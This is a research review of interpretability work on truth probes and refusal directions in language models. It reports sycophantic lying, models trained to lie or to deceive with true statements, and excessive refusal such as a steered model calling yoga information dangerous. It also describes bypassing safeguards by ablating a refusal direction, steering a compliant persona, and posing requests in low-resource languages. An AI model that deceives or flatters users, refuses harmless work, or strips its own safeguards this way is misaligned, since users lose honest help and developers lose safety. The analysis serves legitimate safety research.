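Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blamed the models instead of the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. They counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard.

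| Model (base and chat versions) | Topics on which probes handled negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 (base), 6 of 6 (chat) |

Bao and colleagues found a clear trend, but they examined only one layer of each model, the one where true and false statements were easiest to separate. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities scored nearly 1 on similar statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, it scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10 but did well from the middle layers on.

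Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between true and false statements each of Bürger's two directions explains. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38 percent and the truth direction about 10 percent. These shares depend on the square of a direction's length, so the ratio of nearly four to one is close to that in the example above. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each direction explained about a third. In later layers, the polarity direction faded. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects a stage in the network's processing.

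Bao and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, near the point where the two directions are equally strong and the result for negated statements could go either way. At least part of the inconsistency they attributed to that model therefore seems to come from their choice of layers. More capable models may still separate truth from polarity earlier or more completely, but to show this, researchers would have to compare the models at every layer.

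Poulis and colleagues found two other limits, one of which was difficulty. Their probes did well on single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, but badly on claims such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Scores fell similarly in arithmetic, where probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

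These results are hard to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the questions. If a model has not computed whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, a probe cannot find whether the statement is true. The score of 0.82 suggests that the model had often counted the cities correctly, so the failure on counting is probably due to the probe. In arithmetic with three operations, the model may not have computed the answer.

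The other limit was the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the best direction became nearly perpendicular to the one for the fact alone. Probes trained on arithmetic also transferred better to facts after such an instruction. With two-operation equations, transfer was weak without an instruction but averaged 0.96 with one. Perhaps the instruction causes the model to evaluate a statement that it would otherwise only read. If so, researchers should redescribe the phenomenon slightly by adding the instruction to its precipitating conditions. To support this change, they would need evidence from the model's answers as well as its activations.

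### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with two labels has to put every statement in one of them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this misdescribes what a network can distinguish. They define three classes by how strongly the information that a network has learned supports a statement:

- **True:** the support for the statement reaches a threshold.
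- **False:** the support for its negation reaches a threshold.
- **Neither:** neither one does.

Under this definition, a statement's class depends on what the network has learned, not on whether the statement is true. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it belongs to the third class for a network that has never encountered Bissau. Researchers who train a probe on statements labeled "false" assume that the network has learned what they know.

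Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," which no network could have learned about. They combined these with true and false statements into a set of about 22,700, covering cities, medicines and word meanings. They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their method trains three probes to separate true, false and invented-name statements, each from the other two classes, and then combines the probes. It also examines every word of a statement, because information about truth may not be preserved until the final period.

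The combined probe outperformed probes designed for two classes, including Bürger's, and transferred better from one subject to another. The two-class probes often classified statements about invented places as true or false with high confidence. This is good evidence that the networks contain a signal that a two-class probe misses. It is less clear whether the signal means "no support either way". Every statement in the third class contains an invented name and no other statement does, so a probe might only be detecting unfamiliar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that future work should use more natural cases, such as events after a model's training ended. Those would help because they can involve familiar names.

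Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that true and false are not opposites. The directions for "true" and "false" had a cosine greater than −1, so they did not point in exactly opposite directions. But this could happen even if true and false were exact opposites. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and the third class at (0, 2). With equal numbers in each class, the average of everything except the true statements is (−0.5, 1), so the direction for "true" is (1.5, −1). The direction for "false" is (−1.5, −1) by the same reasoning. Their cosine is

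(−2.25 + 1) / (2.25 + 1) = −0.38

Both directions tilt away from the third class because each probe has to exclude it. The study's probes were trained differently, but they also had to exclude the third class. The cosine is therefore evidence that the third class lies off the line between true and false, but it provides little evidence about whether true and false are opposites.

The models' behavior does not clearly support three classes either. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked models directly to choose among the three, the models tended to pick one answer too often, as Qwen-2.5-14B did with "false". If a network contains a third signal but calls invented cities false, it is not using that signal to choose its answer. In steering experiments, the "true" direction from the three-class method had a standardized effect of 0.44 on the model's preference for correct words, compared with 0.41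 for Bürger's. Steering therefore gives little reason to prefer three classes over two.

### General and specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models represent truth the same way across subjects. It used five types of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction (such as who carried the ring to Mordor), and descriptions of ethical or unethical conduct. In the chat version of Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. This is evidence against dividing truth into these five types, at least in this model.

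The same probes failed on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to please the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again with an added biography saying, for example, that the user has a doctorate in mathematics and believes the answer is A. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five types scored about 0.55 at distinguishing these lies from cases where the model kept its answer. But a probe trained on all the data together did well on all of it, so a general direction does exist.

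Ying and colleagues conclude that networks contain some truth directions that work for every kind of statement, some that work for several kinds and some that work for only one. To find the most specific ones, they removed the general directions from the activations, then trained new probes on each kind of statement separately. These probes worked on their own kind but were close to chance on the others. A general direction can therefore exist even when a probe fails to transfer.

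A probe that works on several kinds of statement does not show that the network has a general signal for truth. Suppose factual statements lie at (1, 0) if true and (−1, 0) if false, while answers to a user lie at (0, 1) if honest and (0, −1) if sycophantic. A probe trained only on the factual statements points along (1, 0) and gives every answer to a user a score of 0. A probe trained on both kinds points along (1, 1) and classifies all of them correctly, even though the network uses a separate direction for each kind.

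Steering gave some support to this explanation. In a smaller Llama model, most of the specific directions raised the odds of correct answers to factual questions over incorrect ones, by about 5 percent on average. The general direction lowered them by about 7 percent. Ying and colleagues suggest that probes may build the general direction out of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes. But the effects were small, and all the test questions were factual, which favors directions that came from facts.

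Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the original 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. Post-training seems to have made the model represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood. They suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though the comparison does not show which change caused the other.

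Sycophancy is the best case for a redescription in this research because it has a distinctive condition, that the user has stated an opinion. But "lying" may be the wrong description. A student who hears a mathematician's answer may sensibly give up their own. If the model does something similar, it no longer has a conflicting belief to hide, and a probe that tracks belief should not react. Researchers could test this by varying the user's stated biography. If a user with no relevant training changes the model's answers as often as a professor does, the model is probably not treating the user's opinion as evidence.

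Ying and colleagues' other difficult dataset is more doubtful. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted true statements as lies because the user would expect false ones. Williams and colleagues cite the usual philosophical definition of lying as asserting what you do not believe. By that definition, an actor who plays a liar and states a fact has not lied. A probe that tracked literal truth would label this dataset backwards and score near 0. The probes scored near 0.5, which shows that the instruction disturbed them, but not that they missed lies.

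### What the direction might track

At least five descriptions fit the simple cases, in which a statement is true, the network has learned it, and nearly everyone accepts it. To choose between them, researchers need to find cases where the descriptions predict different behavior and check whether the proposed direction follows the behavior.

| What the network distinguishes | Behavioral test | Result that would favor this description |
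|---|---|---|
| Whether a statement is true | Train the network on invented reports that a museum has moved, then ask for directions to it | It gives the real address despite the reports |
| What the network itself believes | Do the same, but have the reports add that most people have not heard about the move | It gives the false new address, even when the request does not mention the reports |
| Whether its own output is correct | Show it the same false sentence, once as the user's and once as its own earlier answer | It corrects only the sentence presented as its own |
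| What people commonly accept | Choose a popular error that experts reject, and set a task where relying on it gives the wrong result | It relies on the error, even though it can state what the experts think |
| Several kinds of truth | Find a pressure that makes it give false answers of one kind, then apply it to equally hard questions of other kinds | Only one kind of answer gets worse |

"Berlin is not the capital of France" gets the same label under all of these descriptions, so a probe that fails on such statements is poor whichever description is right. The same applies to most of the differences between layers.

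We should not expect a network to pass the first test, because its only access to the museum is through what it has learned. "The network tracks truth" is therefore best read as shorthand for "the network tracks what it has learned, which is mostly accurate." This redescription is reasonable even if no probe has failed.

Showing that a network believes something takes more than showing that it stores the information. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to a nephew whose uncle gives consistently wrong advice about stocks. The nephew can forecast prices well by reversing the advice, but his forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle invests according to his own beliefs. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they count an internal state as a belief only if it carries information about truth, the network uses it, and it can be wrong. Steering experiments address the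 second requirement. Testing the third requires cases where the network is mistaken, which most of the datasets deliberately exclude. Williams and colleagues report that in later work Herrmann and Levinstein treat such requirements as matters of degree, so a state can be more or less like a belief.

Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions and kept only the answers that a probe trained on simple statements classified as true. Accuracy rose from 55 to 64 percent. Their figures imply that the probe kept about 93 percent of the correct answers and 65 percent of the wrong ones. The wrong answers it kept might be the probe's errors, or the model might have learned them as facts. If the model did learn them as facts, it should rely on them in other tasks too, and the probe would be tracking belief rather than correctness.

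A model's output can also be correct but false when the user asks for a wrong answer. Marks and Tegmark give the example of a model that answers "Paris is in Egypt" after being told to answer incorrectly, which is what the user wanted. They left such cases out, so their direction could represent either the truth of a statement or the correctness of the model's output.

Common acceptance remains a serious alternative to truth as an explanation of what these probes track. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that Azaria and Mitchell labeled as true the statement that humans have five senses, although humans have others, such as balance. Where labels contain popular errors, a probe that tracks common belief will score higher than one that tracks truth. Bao and colleagues think that truth probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts. Finding a clean direction would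 not settle whether it represents truth, because common acceptance could have one too.

To test for belief, researchers need models that say the opposite of what they believe, which are hard to make. *Did You Lie?* reports that most existing models trained to lie do not verifiably do this. It describes 13 newly trained models whose written reasoning gives evidence of the conflicting belief. Detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but every detector based on activations did much worse when the models had been trained to lie. Training may have changed what the models believed, although their written reasoning is evidence against this, or the detectors may have been tracking something about the instruction to lie. Either way, success at detecting prompted lies is weak evidence that a direction represents belief.

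Even an accurate signal of belief would not detect all deception, because a speaker can mislead someone with true statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) reports tests of three open models, some of which could reliably deceive without saying anything false. Researchers who look for deception only in false statements are therefore using the wrong description of it, even if their probe works well.

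## Refusal in language models

Research on refusal began with an apparent success, unlike research on truth probes, which had problems early on with statements as simple as "Berlin is not the capital of France." Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and in 2024 a group of researchers reported that a single direction controlled whether a model did so. Others have since reproduced the basic effect, but they dispute how much it explains and whether "refusal" is one phenomenon.

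### One direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found a direction from the difference between its mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model replied to a question about the health benefits of yoga by saying that the information could be dangerous.

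The researchers scored each response to a harmful request by checking it for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by having a separate model judge whether its content was unsafe. A response can leave out the apology and still contain nothing harmful, so one score alone could mislead.

Arditi and colleagues called the direction "necessary and sufficient" for refusal because removing it stopped refusals and adding it caused them. A building's main switch passes the same two tests for lighting, but it doesn't explain how a lamp works. Similarly, a direct localization can be true but explain little about how the phenomenon works.

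The meaning of the direction was also unclear. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the direction could have represented the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two.

### More directions for the same behavior

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead of averaging activations. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that each controlled refusal. Mixtures of these directions generally worked too, though less reliably in larger sets. If the directions are **b**₁ … **b**ₙ, a mixture is

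**r** = λ₁**b**₁ + λ₂**b**₂ + … + λₙ**b**ₙ

where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Together the mixtures form a cone.

Perpendicular directions can still influence each other, because later layers combine them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others at any layer, and found several. In a small Gemma model, removing several together had more effect than removing one, and they concluded that multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

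A simple example shows why this conclusion may go too far. Suppose a network records two signs of harm as the numbers *x* and *y*, and refuses when *x* + *y* is greater than 1.5. A typical harmful request gives (1, 1) and a harmless one gives (0, 0). Removing either number from the harmful request leaves a total of 1, so the network no longer refuses. Adding 2 to either number makes it refuse the harmless request. The network still refuses a more blatant request at (2, 2) after one number is removed, but not after both are. Each number therefore controls refusal without affecting the other, and removing both does more than removing one. Yet the network has only one refusal mechanism, which adds the two numbers and compares the total with a threshold.

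Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that optimizing all their directions toward the same target responses may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Their results still show that directions other than the original one could control refusal. But the results give no reason to change the description of the models' behavior, since the models still refuse the same requests under the same conditions.

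### Recognizing harm and declining

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, investigated what the original comparison had detected. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they used cases where models mistakenly answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the user's request, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the user's words, they resembled those for other requests that the model answered. The models therefore seem to encode harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

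Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would produce different words. They asked the model whether a given request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a dangerous request, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". This result fits a direction that promotes words of refusal better than one that represents harm.

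The separation is less clear in other models. In a similar test, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that a harm direction reversed 33 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. It reversed 23 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, but none in a stricter version of the test with a random direction for comparison. *HARC* (2026) reports that the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions changes with depth, and that in Llama-3.1-8B they differ most in the late layers.

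A finding about Gemma-2-9B is harder to reconcile with Zhao's account. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction by comparing harmless requests that the model wrongly refused with harmless ones it answered. This direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction, which is computed by comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. They took both directions from activations near the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect the decision to refuse. If that held for Gemma, the two directions should have been similar.

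By Colaço's standard, separate directions are only a reason to look for differences in behavior. Reblitz-Richardson found one by removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters. Refusals fell from 25 percent of the test requests to none, while accuracy on moral judgments hardly changed (from 75 to 73 percent). In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy from 75 to 60 percent, and removing random directions did not have this effect. Refusal can therefore be cleanly separated from moral judgment in OLMo-3, but only partly in Llama.

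To learn why, Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of closely matched requests that called for opposite judgments. Copying activations from one request to the other should shift the model's judgment, its tendency to refuse, or both. He copied only the part that lay along a number of "moral" directions, and measured how much of the full effect this reproduced. The results for OLMo-3 were:

| Moral directions copied | Effect on judgment | Effect on refusal |
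|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Judgment in OLMo-3 seems to depend on a wide range of moral information. Refusal seems to depend on little beyond the harm in the request, since a single harm direction reproduced 33 percent of the effect. But there were only 42 pairs, and the only confidence interval reported for the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions reproduced about as much of the effect on refusal (85 percent) as on judgment (79 percent).

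Two models can produce the same kind of refusal through different mechanisms, just as a governor and a worker at the valve can both keep an engine at a steady speed. The difference in mechanism still suggests a behavioral test. Llama should refuse more requests that are disloyal or unfair but dangerous to nobody than the other model does, after adjusting for how often each model refuses dangerous requests.

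### Uneven refusal across languages

Language is a better condition for testing the split because it can be varied without interfering with the network. Models often comply with a harmful request in one language but refuse it in another. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that Qwen3-30B-A3B complied with 7 percent of harmful requests in English and an average of 28 percent in Indian languages. The model might fail to recognize the harm in those languages, or recognize it and still not refuse.

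Kompella and Mahajan studied this mainly in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. In its middle layers, the harm direction for English had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the directions for five Indian languages. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. When they added the harm direction at each step of the response, Sarvam refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4 percent of the harmless ones. They concluded that the difference between languages does not come from a failure to detect harm.

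Their own figures suggest that the harm signal may be weaker in the Indian languages, even if its direction is the same as in English. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was at least 1.5 times as large in English as in any of the Indian languages, and a probe for harm was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Strengthening the harm signal restored many refusals, as one would expect if the signal had been too weak. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) also found, in three models and 18 languages, that harm often stays detectable where refusal fails, but less so in the languages with the least training data.

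To meet Colaço's standard, researchers could ask a model in Hindi whether a request would cause harm and then make the request in a separate conversation. If the model says yes as often as it does in English but declines less often, recognizing harm and declining the request are behaviorally distinct under an ordinary condition.

Another dissociation appears in models that process text by running the same layers several times. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that when one such model ran with much less computation than usual, a harm probe kept 96 percent of its normal score above chance, while refusal fell to 16 percent of its normal value and ability on other tasks fell to 40 percent. The comparison is somewhat unequal because a probe only has to read information from the activations, while the model has to use it to write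 a refusal.

Even a clean separation between recognizing harm and declining would not show that refusal comes in two kinds, because the two could be successive operations in one activity, as decarboxylation and the transfer of hydrogen are in fermentation. But a model can also recognize harm without declining, as when someone asks it to classify a request, and it can decline a request that involves no harm. The best reading is that recognizing harm is a separate phenomenon that also contributes to one kind of refusal.

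### Reasons for refusing

Joad and colleagues examined refusals with other causes. They compared eleven sets of requests in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six sets concerned safety or policy, including hate speech, crime and professional advice. Requests in other sets asked for something a language model can't do, treated the model as a person, left out necessary information or had no definite answer. The last set tested refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

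The directions for these sets differed, with typical cosines between them of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma. The cosines ranged from 0.92 between crime and hate speech to −0.06 between incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Two samples from the same set gave almost the same direction, so chance does not explain the differences. Subject matter might explain them, because requests about crime and incomplete requests differ in topic as well as in the reason for refusing. Joad and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

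Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had much the same effect. Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of the requests it should refuse and 93 to 100 percent of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a shared control knob, but any directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike. At moderate strengths, the safety directions increased refusals faster than the others did. In Qwen, adding the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate unchanged at 50 percent.

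Removing a direction was more informative. Gemma had refused every request in the safety and policy sets, but without its safety direction it refused at most 15 percent of each set. It still refused 34 to 45 percent of the requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, exceeded its abilities or treated it as a person. Removing the direction had eliminated more than half of its refusals of these requests too, so they shared something with the safety refusals, but the remaining refusals must have depended on something else.

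The split by reason passes Colaço's test most easily because these refusals have different inhibiting conditions, which a user or developer can change. If a question is incomplete, the user can supply the missing detail and should get an answer, whereas more detail will not usually make a dangerous request acceptable. If a model declines to check today's weather because it has no internet access, giving it access removes the obstacle. The people who built the test sets had already divided requests this way. As with H.M., research on the mechanism supported a distinction that behavior alone could justify.

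### The wording of a refusal

A refusal's wording usually reflects its reason, but researchers can separate the two. Joad and colleagues took harmful requests that each model already refused, added different directions to the model's activations, and classified the replies. The table gives the most common type of reply for four of the directions.

| Source of the direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
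|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | "I am unable to" (100%) | Safety or ethics (48%) | Safety or ethics (64%) |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | "I am unable to" (100%) | "Your request is unclear" (40%) | "I am unable to" (84%) |
| Incomplete requests | "Your request is unclear" (76%) | "Your request is unclear" (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Requests for help with crime | Safety or ethics (88%) | Safety or ethics (92%) | Safety or ethics (100%) |

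The link between direction and wording is strong in Gemma but weaker in the other two models. Each figure comes from only 25 requests.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, changed the wording of Gemma-2-9B's refusals to questions about its hidden instructions. The model normally declines to reveal these by describing itself as a language model. When they added the direction for harmful content, it still refused more than 80 percent of the time, but its use of terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Adding random directions gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16.

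The two kinds of refusal also seemed able to fail independently. Removing features associated with harmful content reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 percent but left refusals of questions about the model at 100 percent. Removing features associated with questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35 percent but refusals of harmful requests only to 95 percent. This resembles the double dissociation that the argument from H.M.'s case lacked.

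Half of this result is weaker than it looks, because the percentages came from a search for typical phrases. As judged by a language model, the intervention reduced formal refusals of questions about Gemma from 65 to 40 percent but raised evasive replies from 35 to 50 percent. Only the remaining 10 percent of replies were neither. The intervention had mostly changed how Gemma avoided the question. The test also used only 10 to 20 requests of each kind.

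Wording is therefore better treated as a feature of refusals than as a way to sort them. The stated reason can also be wrong. For example, adding the refusal direction to a model can produce a reply that describes information about yoga as dangerous. Sorting by wording alone would group that reply with refusals of harmful requests.

### Persona

A chat model usually writes as a polite, cautious assistant, a character that researchers call its persona. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a direction for a compliant persona and added it to two models. On 313 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 97.4 to 1.6 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.0 to 31.9 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so one was not simply the reverse of the other.

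However, the intervention partly broke Llama. Only about 42 percent of its replies bypassed refusal, and 56 percent were degenerate, a label that includes incoherent text.

Zhong and Li brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8 percent by removing the persona direction, but they removed it at the same layer where they had added it, which largely undid their own change. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and it restored refusals to 85.9 percent in Llama and 75.7 percent in Qwen. Removing a random direction there had almost no effect. Adding the refusal direction before the persona direction did not restore refusals, but adding it afterwards restored some. The persona therefore seems to interfere with expressing a refusal that the model has already computed.

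This is a reason to add a condition to the description of refusal without splitting it. "The model refuses harmful requests" would become "the model refuses harmful requests while it keeps its usual persona." For the new condition to meet Colaço's standard, refusals would also have to vary with persona in models with unaltered activations.

### The case for keeping one category

The effects of steering give some support to a single category, even allowing for the problem at high strengths. Directions from very different requests can all make a model refuse more, and removing a safety direction also weakens refusals that have nothing to do with safety. Joad and colleagues also found that, at one layer of Gemma, any two of the eleven sets shared between 787 and 973 of the 1,000 features most associated with refusal. A list that long may include features that respond to almost any unusual request,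 so this overlap is weaker evidence than the effects of removal.

Representations of refusal are also similar in quite different kinds of network. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes using a single rotation to carry the refusal representation from a transformer, the usual design for language models, into Falcon-Mamba, which combines information from different words in another way. The rotated representation still controlled refusal. Developers train many models on similar text and similar examples of refusing, which might explain the similarity. Even then, the similarity would be a reason to expect one description of refusal to be useful for both kinds of network.

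Evaluators have a more practical argument. To compare two models, they need to count how often each one declines, and they can do that without knowing why. Joad and colleagues tested how reliably refusals can be counted, using 450 responses. Three people agreed about whether 401 of them were refusals. An automatic classifier matched their verdict on 96.3 percent of those, and a search for typical refusal phrases matched it on 90.0 percent. The 49 disputed responses included one that asked what food a friend likes before suggesting a restaurant, and one that said an AI can't give specific advice on pests but then offered general information. A category can be useful even if people disagree about one case in nine, provided evaluators report those cases separately.

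The number of refusals alone is a poor measure of safety. If a model stops refusing because its replies have become incoherent, that number falls without a matching rise in harmful help. Evaluators who want to know about harm have to measure it directly, as Arditi and colleagues did with their second score.

To correct a model that refuses a harmless request, a developer needs to know why it refused. The model may have misclassified the request as harmful, or it may have classified the request correctly and declined anyway. The first problem calls for better detection of harm, and the second for a change in when the model declines. Zhao and colleagues used this distinction to build a safeguard that relies on a model's harmfulness signal and ignores whether the model refuses. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, the safeguard was right 75 percent of the time,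 compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.
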